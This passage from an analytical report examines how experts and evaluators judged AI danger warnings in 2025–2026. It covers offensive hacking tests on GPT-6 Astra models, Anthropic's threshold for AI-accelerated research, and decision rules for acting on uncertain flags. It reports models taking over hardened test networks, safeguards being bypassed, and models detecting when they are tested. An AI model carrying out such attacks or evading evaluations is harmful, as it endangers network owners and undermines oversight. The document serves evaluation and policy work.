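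Others complained that they had no way to form a view. In The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, Pavel Gurvich of the security company Tenzai objects to "very bold claims that we can't assess". Only a few of the organisations that had used Mythos would discuss it with the newspaper. One was Cisco, whose head of security found it significantly more powerful than existing systems in some areas. Cisco had tried the model, but it was not a neutral judge, because it had chosen to be Anthropic's partner and sells security products. In the first month, most of those with access had business with Anthropic, and few people who were free to speak had been able to use the model. AISI was an exception, so its short, qualified report is more valuable than most of the commentary.

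### What happened after April

The case for taking Mythos seriously looked stronger or weaker depending on the month:

- **May:** AISI tested a newer version, which took over the simulated network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, which the first version had failed to do, in three of ten, as Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports.
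- **June:** Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale with added safeguards.
- **22 September:** Software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but Alexander Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.
- **3 November:** The NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws, according to Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.
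- **24 November:** The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.
- **5 December:** The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dated AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure to at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.)

In June, Marcus claimed vindication in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, writing that the world had not ended and that Anthropic was now selling what it had called too dangerous. He noted that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement had moved to Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and accused them of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release". But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to sell such models once it had better safeguards, and its partners had used the two months since then to fix flaws. The later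 release is weak evidence for either view, because one would expect it whether the company had invented the danger or reduced it.

The autumn reports show that attackers were using AI more, but not that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was correct. The NCSC attributed the rise to easily available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It said that attackers were not exploiting any new kind of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits what Swire and Ciaran Martin expected better than it fits a flood of attacks using previously unknown flaws.

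The agencies also did not publish figures showing how large the increase was. The NCSC wrote of "a marked rise", and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The NCSC also described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect. Some of the rise could therefore come from investigators recognising AI's involvement more often, although this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

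The NCSC's statements of 3 and 24 November could both be true. AI-assisted attacks may have risen sharply from a low level while total exploitation did not keep pace with the enormous number of newly discovered flaws. Attacks also take time to investigate and report. The NCSC later said the increase had begun in September, when people were still remarking on its absence. Anyone who judged the April warning on evidence published in September would have been using data that were already out of date.

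AISI's doubt about well-defended networks has also become less reassuring. In December it reported on a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all twelve attempts, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The network still had nobody defending it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The NCSC cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Yet it titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), using the phrase that Schneier had thought premature in April. Schneier may still have been right about Mythos, since the NCSC was describing newer models, but an official who stopped monitoring AI's cyber capabilities because of his verdict would have been badly prepared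 for the December result.

Of the April verdicts, "a big deal, but not a catastrophe" has held up best so far. LeCun's dismissive post was too short to show whether he meant that the capability was imaginary or only that the public reaction was excessive. His dismissal looks poor if he meant the first, and better if he meant only the second.

### The PHP flaw, October 2026

In October, several teams using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP that could let an attacker take control of the computer running a website. The PHP Foundation announced it would release fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, but the fix became public more than six hours early. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *The Hackening* that Amazon had seen attackers exploiting the flaw four days before that. Some sites closed temporarily to wait for the fix, and the Internet Archive went offline after its staff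 noticed attacks.

This was the easiest of the four cases to check. PHP's code is public, so once the fix was out, any competent programmer could confirm that the flaw was real without having to trust an AI company. Dan Lorenc, whose company released the fix early, said his team had independently found the same problem in one night by giving an AI model a basic prompt.

Its consequences were much less clear. Joshua Achiam, who had worked at OpenAI, compared the moment to 1 March 2020, just before the COVID-19 lockdowns, and wondered whether "internet lockdowns" would follow in a couple of months. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that people at a small conference the week before had predicted a severely hostile internet within six to twelve months. Some recommended preparing for interruptions to water and power. Mowshowitz advised basic precautions but not panic.

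Scepticism had arrived before the flaw became public. On 14 October, Lawson (2026) argued in *The Day After 2* that American officials and companies had been imagining catastrophic cyberattacks for thirty years, often in ways that served their own interests. One exercise, published in 1996, had Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on the United States. Lawson's history is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the likelihood of any predicted catastrophe. It is a weaker guide when a new tool has made flaws much easier to find, because nothing comparable happened in the past thirty years.

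A week after the disclosure, Troy Hunt (2026) wrote in *Weekly Update 527* that there had been no internet-destroying outages and that it had taken days to find a single breach that anyone could reliably attribute to the flaw. Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked, so he was well placed to hear about stolen data and had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

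Mowshowitz had already offered another explanation for a mild outcome by comparing the emergency to the Y2K bug, which might have caused serious trouble in 2000 if programmers had not spent years fixing it. The Internet Archive's staff had indeed worked overnight to repair their systems.

Hunt doubted that repairs fully explained the mild outcome, because a huge number of neglected websites had not been fixed. These sites serve as a rough comparison group, which most successful warnings lack. If the flaw had been easy to exploit, attackers should have taken over many of these sites, and he saw no sign that they had. The comparison is imperfect because attackers may not bother with abandoned sites, and their owners may not notice an intrusion for months. But it is much better evidence than the fact that nothing terrible happened.

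Hunt's finding is evidence against the prediction of immediate, internet-wide disruption. It cannot settle the predictions made at the conference, which run until at least April 2027, and even Achiam's window of a couple of months had not quite passed by early December. The flaw also shows how an expert can miss something, because somebody had discovered it in 2024 but, according to Mowshowitz, people did not consider it significant at the time.

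### Nathan Lambert checks his own verdict

A few weeks before the PHP flaw became public, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if anyone had been able to download Mythos in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model that he considered about as capable. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

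On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert went back to what people had written in April to check whether they had predicted disaster, as he remembered. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos" if attackers could use it, which Lambert thought more reasonable. Anthropic had written only that the consequences could be severe.

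Two of these predictions were about what would happen if Mythos leaked. Anthropic kept control of the model, so nobody can score them directly. GLM-5.3 is an imperfect substitute, because by the time it appeared, companies had spent months fixing flaws that AI had found. Attackers with Mythos in April would have faced software without those fixes. The calm that followed GLM-5.3 is therefore compatible with both Lambert's view that a leak in April would have been tolerable and Wiblin's view that it would have been a disaster.

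Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He also regretted using the word "fine" without defining it, since whether expensive, hurried changes to the world's software count as fine might depend on how much trouble a reader had expected. His original post had allowed for "a clear increase in cybersecurity incidents", so the NCSC's announcement three weeks later did not contradict him. Without that phrase, readers would probably have taken the announcement as proof that he was wrong.

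### Why these cases give no error rate

The number of false alarms among the four warnings depends on what each warning is taken to predict. If they are read as predicting catastrophe within a few months, all four were false alarms, although Anthropic's espionage report described an attack that had already happened, so it could be correct without a later catastrophe. If they are read as predicting that people would eventually misuse AI in the ways described, the first three appear to have been correct. The PHP warning was correct if it meant that the flaw was dangerous, but a false alarm if it meant that the internet would stop working that week.

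Four warnings are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms well, even if everyone agreed on which of them were false. If one of four randomly chosen warnings proved false, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 81%. These four were also not chosen at random. People remember them because they caused arguments, so the sample omits quiet warnings that proved correct and obscure ones that came to nothing. It also omits important results that nobody flagged, such as the PHP flaw in 2024, which most people still would not know about if AI had not found it again. Without those results, nobody can calculate experts' recall, the share of important results that they flagged.

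The cases also overlap. Three concern hacking, and the last two grew out of the same improvement in AI's ability to find flaws. Amodei helped issue the first three warnings, and LeCun and Marcus each criticized more than one. If LeCun is too dismissive of AI companies' warnings in general, his errors in two cases are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

A usable error rate would require a list of warnings and of results nobody warned about, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, with a stated harm and a deadline for each. The comparison below can show only which parts of the early verdicts still hold as of December 2026.

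| Warning | What outsiders could check early on | Early sceptical view | Later events | What has held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A small version and selected samples | Hype about ordinary progress | No strong evidence of misuse in 2019; influence operations used later models, with little reach | Critics' doubts about harm from this model; OpenAI's description of possible misuse |
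| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Almost nothing | Unproven, or a bid for regulation | Other attackers used AI to run much of their work in 2026 | The complaint about missing evidence; the claim that such attacks were possible |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A few fixed flaws and AISI's tests | Marketing, or only an incremental advance | More AI-assisted attacks by autumn, mostly on familiar weaknesses | "A big deal", but no catastrophe so far |
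| PHP flaw, October 2026 | The code and the fix | Predictions of cyber catastrophe have failed for thirty years | Brief closures, but no internet-wide outage after a week | The flaw was serious; immediate disruption on a huge scale did not follow |

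## How developers and evaluators decide that a danger threshold has been crossed

Commentators could take months to work out what the Mythos and PHP warnings meant, but a developer has to decide before releasing a model which safeguards it needs. Several companies have therefore written down in advance which abilities would require more protection. These capability thresholds are the closest thing in AI to the fire alarms Grace described, because the company chooses the trigger and the response before anyone is under pressure.

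### How a threshold works

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tests each new model, a group of staff reviews the results and recommends a rating, and the company's leaders make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version, a model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. The level above, "Critical", requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

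Tests alone can't settle the rating, because the threshold is defined by what a novice could do in the world, not by a test score. People can also disagree about what counts as "meaningful". The reviewers face the same questions as any other expert assessing an AI result, but they have a deadline and work for a company that wants to release the model.

### From proof of danger to "cannot be ruled out"

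In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards on the basis of test evidence that fell short of showing that a model was dangerous.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards its policy requires for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that ability, as it had done for every earlier model, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had it. In one of Anthropic's tests, people who used Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

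OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. Three months earlier, it had judged o3, the model that matched the virologists, to be below the same threshold.

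In a made-up example, a developer tests 40 models over several years, and four of them are dangerous. If it waits for proof of danger, it adds safeguards to one of the four and to none of the harmless models. If it acts whenever the tests leave serious doubt, it adds them to all four and to 12 of the 36 harmless ones. The weaker standard raises recall from 25% to 100% and lowers precision from 100% to 25%. It avoids three misses but adds 12 false alarms, which is probably worthwhile if the safeguards only block a few biology questions and the harm would be an epidemic.

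A poor test lets dangerous models through if the company requires proof of danger, and produces false alarms if it requires reassurance. This difference matters more as models improve, because many tests have become too easy to separate a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic's best tests of automated research had reached that point by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. False alarms should therefore become more common even if developers keep the same standard.

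A precautionary rating is also easy to mistake for a finding of danger. When OpenAI made its July 2025 decision, it did not claim that ChatGPT agent could help a beginner make a weapon. The novice trial later found no clear benefit from models of about the same age, so the 2025 decisions may have been false alarms about that danger.

Recognizing that a threshold has been crossed reduces risk only if the required response works. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. ai.rud.is describes the disclosure as a quiet retroactive downgrade of the company's assessment of chemical and biological risk. Anyone who assumed the safeguards were fully effective during those months would have underestimated the risk, even if the company had rated the model correctly.

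### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy also covers AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that each model would help to build the next, until capabilities improved faster than anyone could check them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
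- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The word "expects" lowers the standard of proof further than the biology decisions did. Anthropic can meet this threshold before the acceleration has happened.

Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. In May, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people's answers to such questions are badly calibrated. METR also said that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

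The public version of the next edition, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

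METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell whether the company was at 1.2 or 1.97, and only 1.97 would be a reason to prepare. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Under the standard Anthropic used for Opus 4, its private wording would have been enough to trigger the threshold in August.

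### METR's estimate

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed rests on eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Most of the team agreed on the estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks and takes March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. It depends heavily on the method:

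| Basis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not about the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later increase look larger. In that case, progress could have doubled compared with METR's baseline without doubling compared with the "fastest sustained rate" in Anthropic's threshold.

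METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the increase. It was much less sure of its 80% estimate of AI's share, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

Anthropic redacted evidence that included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. METR reports that the company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since a description of how a company doubled its pace would help its competitors. But Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The figures that remain public would support anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

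### How others responded within days

Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its report on 5 November. A day later Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

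That is consistent with a policy worded "observe or expect", but it doesn't settle whether the threshold had been met in August, which METR thought plausible. An expectation is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic could have made its expectation checkable by publishing the speed it expected, a date and a probability.

Cotra tried to test METR's figure by asking how much faster researchers would have to work to produce it. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

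speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing).

With the same computing, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is close to Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence, and developers in its 2025 trial had felt faster while working more slowly. Different but equally reasonable assumptions would also have moved Cotra's figure well away from 12.

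The AI Futures Project published its revised forecast for 2027 on the same day as Anthropic's statement, and named METR's report as the biggest influence on the forecast. Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

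One way to get 1.7 is to raise METR's estimate of 2 to the power of 0.8, AI's supposed share of the acceleration. Applying the same calculation to METR's whole range gives 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, there would have been little reason for surprise. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

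The group also tried several other methods, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but these methods shared much of their evidence. Two extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much research it had automated and from its staff's reports of their own speed, so an error in what the company measured or chose to disclose could affect several forecasts at once. An official should therefore treat the revision as a consequence of METR's report, not as independent confirmation of it.

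Mowshowitz barely changed his view because he already believed progress had accelerated, and he criticised others for being surprised. The size of a forecaster's revision in November therefore reflects their view in October more than the strength of METR's case.

### The Critical rating for hacking

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical. Within months, by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it had concluded that both models met the threshold.

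The UK's AI Security Institute then published evidence from outside the company. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardened network with no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
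|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Every run attacked the same network, so the success rate on other networks is even less certain.

The results are mainly relevant to the second way of reaching Critical. The models started from a general goal and found a route that nobody had planted. They also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier networks. This is good evidence that the attack was new.

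The test is weaker evidence that the models could attack a well-protected target from start to finish. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the setup error meant that the models effectively started as attackers who were already partly inside the network, although they had no passwords. The network had automated defences but no human defenders, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. The institute plans to include separate tests of getting into the network and moving around it in the next version. It still says the results support the Critical rating and regards them as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

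Evidence on the first route to Critical is more mixed. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". That is a large improvement, but it falls short of the first route, which requires attacks of every severity on many well-protected systems. The definition requires only one of the two routes, so OpenAI's rating can be right even if GPT-6 Astra does not meet the first.

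The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the tests measured the models' ability rather than the danger from the version on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on hacking help and reserved a more permissive version for approved security professionals. How much the models raise the risk depends on how well these limits work, which the network test did not measure.

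The institute's own experts also misjudged the speed of progress. They spent five months building Zero Energy, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every attempt, but the next models tested succeeded every time. Evaluators therefore had no partial successes to warn them, and a test that the latest models always pass can't measure how much better their successors are.

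### An international panel's interim updates

The International AI Safety Report is an attempt at timely judgement by people who neither build the models nor depend on one company for access. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries support it. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio then argued that AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report, and the panel issued two shorter updates that autumn.

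The October update concluded that recent progress had come mostly from training models to reason step by step and letting them use more computation while answering, and less from making them larger. It noted that several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. It also found early signs that models could detect when they were being tested, which makes a reassuring test result less reliable. Effects on overall employment were still small. The November update found that safeguards had improved, but skilled attackers could still get past them within ten attempts about half the time. At least 12 companies had published or updated safety policies during the year, though there was little evidence of how well the policies worked.

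These conclusions were careful, and the separation of capabilities from effects has held up well. But the panel reported the biology decisions of May and July without judging independently whether the models had crossed a threshold, which it could hardly have done while working mainly from published evidence. The October update came almost five months after Anthropic acted on Opus 4, so it was more useful to a government that wanted an overview than to anyone deciding whether to release a model.

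### Inside and outside judges

The judges with the most access tend to have the strongest interest in the verdict, and those with the least interest often arrive late.

| Judge | Access | Speed | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Internal data and the model itself | Before release | Sells the model and pays for the safeguards |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Eleven weeks | Unpaid, but needs companies to let it return |
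| AI Security Institute | OpenAI's model before release, without safeguards | Tested in four days, published 18 days later | Nothing to sell, but needs developers' cooperation |
| International panel | Mostly published evidence | Months | No product, but many contributors and governments to satisfy |
| Independent forecasters | Published evidence | Days | Reputations tied to earlier predictions |

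A developer may have reasons both to publicise a danger and to play it down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's share filing as meaning that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to competitors otherwise. Saying that research has doubled in speed may therefore attract investors, but it may also invite regulation and oblige the company to follow its own policy.

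METR's independence also varied from one review to the next. In September, METR had ten business days of access for a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although Anthropic removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. But Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

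METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These disclosures don't remove the pressure, but they let readers take it into account, which is rarely possible with a company's own report.

Outsiders without such access can judge a company's public scores correctly and still be wrong about how fast it is progressing. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The case for a lasting acceleration became much stronger once METR added models that Anthropic was using internally but had not released.

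## Which indicators should trigger a warning or a response

Even a judge with good access and no stake in the answer will usually be uncertain, so someone has to decide how much certainty to require before acting. In the earlier invented example, the panel flagged about 23 results in a year, and 3 of them mattered. An official should therefore give any one flag about a 13% chance of being right. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how burdensome a response would be and how much harm it would prevent.

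### How likely is likely enough?

Call the probability that a result matters *p*, the loss if it matters and nobody acts *L*, the cost of acting *C*, and the share of the loss that acting averts *e*. Doing nothing brings an expected loss of *pL*. Acting costs *C* whether or not the result matters, and leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is the better choice if

*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*,

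which simplifies to

*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

Suppose *L* is 500 and *e* is 0.6, so acting on a result that matters saves 300. A response costing 10 is worth taking if *p* is above 10/300, or 3.3%, but one costing 60 is worth taking only if *p* is above 60/300, or 20%. If *p* is 13%, the official should take only the first response.

More realistically, the cheap response might avert 30% of the loss and the expensive one 60%, since nobody would need the expensive one if both averted the same share. The cheap response is then worth taking when the probability that the result matters is above 10/150, or 6.7%. Moving up to the expensive one costs another 50 and saves another 150 if the result matters, so it is worth doing above 50/150, or 33%. The main argument for preparing graded responses is that an official with both options can respond cheaply to a 13% flag, while an official with only the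 expensive option would have to ignore it.

Nobody knows *L*, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the loss were a hundred times larger, the threshold for the cheap response would fall to 0.07%, which is below even the chance that an unflagged result matters. The safeguard should then be permanent rather than wait for a flag. Anyone can use the same arithmetic to justify almost any measure by assuming a large enough catastrophe, so an official should also ask for evidence about *e*, because a measure that averts nothing is worthless however large the danger.

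### Checking again before an expensive response

Suppose the official can order a second test, which catches 80% of the results that matter and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If its errors are independent of the panel's, it will confirm on average 2.4 of the 3 correct flags and 2 of the 20 false ones. About 55% of confirmed flags are then correct (2.4 of 4.4), which is enough to justify the expensive response. Only 3% of unconfirmed flags are correct (0.6 of 18.6), which no longer justifies even the cheap one.

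Without the test, the best policy is to use the cheap response for all 23 flags, which costs 230 and averts 450, for a net gain of 220. With the test, the official can use the expensive response for only the 4.4 confirmed flags, which costs 264 and averts 720, for a net gain of 456. The test raises the net gain by 236, so it is worth ordering if it costs less than about 10 for each of the 23 flags.

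This depends heavily on the second test being independent of the panel. Suppose that half the time the test repeats the panel's verdict, perhaps because both rely on the same leaked benchmark questions. It would confirm 90% of the correct flags and 55% of the false ones, and a confirmed flag would be right only about 20% of the time. An official who believed the two were independent would put that chance at 55% and overreact. Asking a second panel from the same field may therefore add little, whereas a laboratory trial can correct an error that everyone made in reading a test score.

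Waiting can also leave too little time for a response to work. If the delay cut the share of the loss that the expensive response averts from 60% to 20%, the probability threshold for choosing it over doing nothing would rise from 20% to 60%, and even a confirmed flag would not reach that threshold. It is usually better to start the cheap response and order the second test immediately.

Some outside checks are fast enough to allow an easy fix before a model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such check, which assessed the model's biological abilities. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability. It also found that an early version rarely refused requests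 to evade screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio could do the assessment only because OpenAI granted access.

### What false alarms cost: tornado warnings

Weather forecasters have tolerated a high rate of false alarms for decades. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study of how people in the south-eastern states respond to them. Sheltering for a short time is a minor inconvenience and a tornado can kill, so low precision may be acceptable. But people might stop taking shelter after too many false alarms.

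In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, several of which the researchers accounted for.

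Survey results are less consistent. In one survey, people in counties with more false alarms responded less to warnings, although they had no accurate idea of their county's false alarm rate. *Cry Wolf Effect?* used four surveys with 4,162 participants and found no link between a county's actual rate and whether people took shelter. People may not do in a storm what they report in a survey, so the casualty figures probably deserve more weight.

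Lost trust belongs in the decision rule as an extra cost of being wrong. If every false alarm costs a further *K*, acting pays off when

*p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*eL* + *K*).

In the original example, with *e* at 0.6, a *K* of 20 would raise the threshold for the cheap response from 3.3% to 9.4%. The 13% flag would still justify that response, but by a much smaller margin.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Tornado forecasters issue many warnings and soon learn which ones were right, so they can measure their error rate and improve it. AI warnings are few, and some are never clearly shown to be right or wrong. AI models also become more powerful from year to year, unlike tornadoes. A false alarm about GPT-2 in 2019 is therefore weak evidence about a model released in 2026, but people who remember it may treat it as strong evidence.

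### A public scale: asteroids

Astronomers use a graded system to announce dangers that will probably come to nothing. The Torino scale, adopted in 1999, rates asteroids from 0 to 10 by combining the probability of an impact with its energy. Each level has a fixed description of who should pay attention. At level 3, for example, astronomers should pay attention, as should the public and officials if the encounter is less than a decade away.

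The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale in January 2025. NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 peaked at 3.1% in February, and within a week new observations had reduced it almost to zero. Astronomers expect this pattern because early observations leave a wide band of possible paths, of which the Earth may fill 1%. As new observations narrow the band, the Earth fills a larger share of it and the estimated chance of impact rises. Usually the band then narrows enough to exclude the Earth, and the estimate falls to almost zero. A warning that grows and then collapses therefore does not mean that the first estimate was careless.

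Officials could copy the fixed descriptions and assigned responsibilities used for asteroid warnings, and could explain in advance that most early flags about AI will come to nothing. They could not copy the numbers, because astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from measured positions and undisputed physical laws, while members of the biosecurity panel gave widely different estimates of outbreak risk. Astronomers can also learn more about an asteroid by continuing to observe it, but developers may replace an AI model before anyone has finished studying it.

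### Comparing the candidates

A good indicator gives people time to act, is closely connected to real harm and is hard for interested parties to manipulate. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Lead time | Link to real harm | Resistance to interested parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from a recorded forecast or trend | Long | Weak; shows that progress was misjudged | High if the forecast and the test were fixed beforehand |
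| Time horizon | Long | Weak to moderate; mostly software tasks | Moderate; evaluators need access to models |
| Uplift trial | Short; trials are slow | Strong for the danger tested | High if outsiders run it |
| Independent reproduction | Days to months after the result | None by itself; shows that the result is real | High |
| Cost per success | Moderate | Moderate; shows who could afford an attack | Moderate; depends on the test set-up |
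| Incident counts | Little or none | Strong | Moderate; victims may stay silent |
| Internal research speed | Potentially the longest | Indirect | Low; companies control the data |
| Expert agreement | Usually short | Depends on the evidence behind it | Low to moderate |

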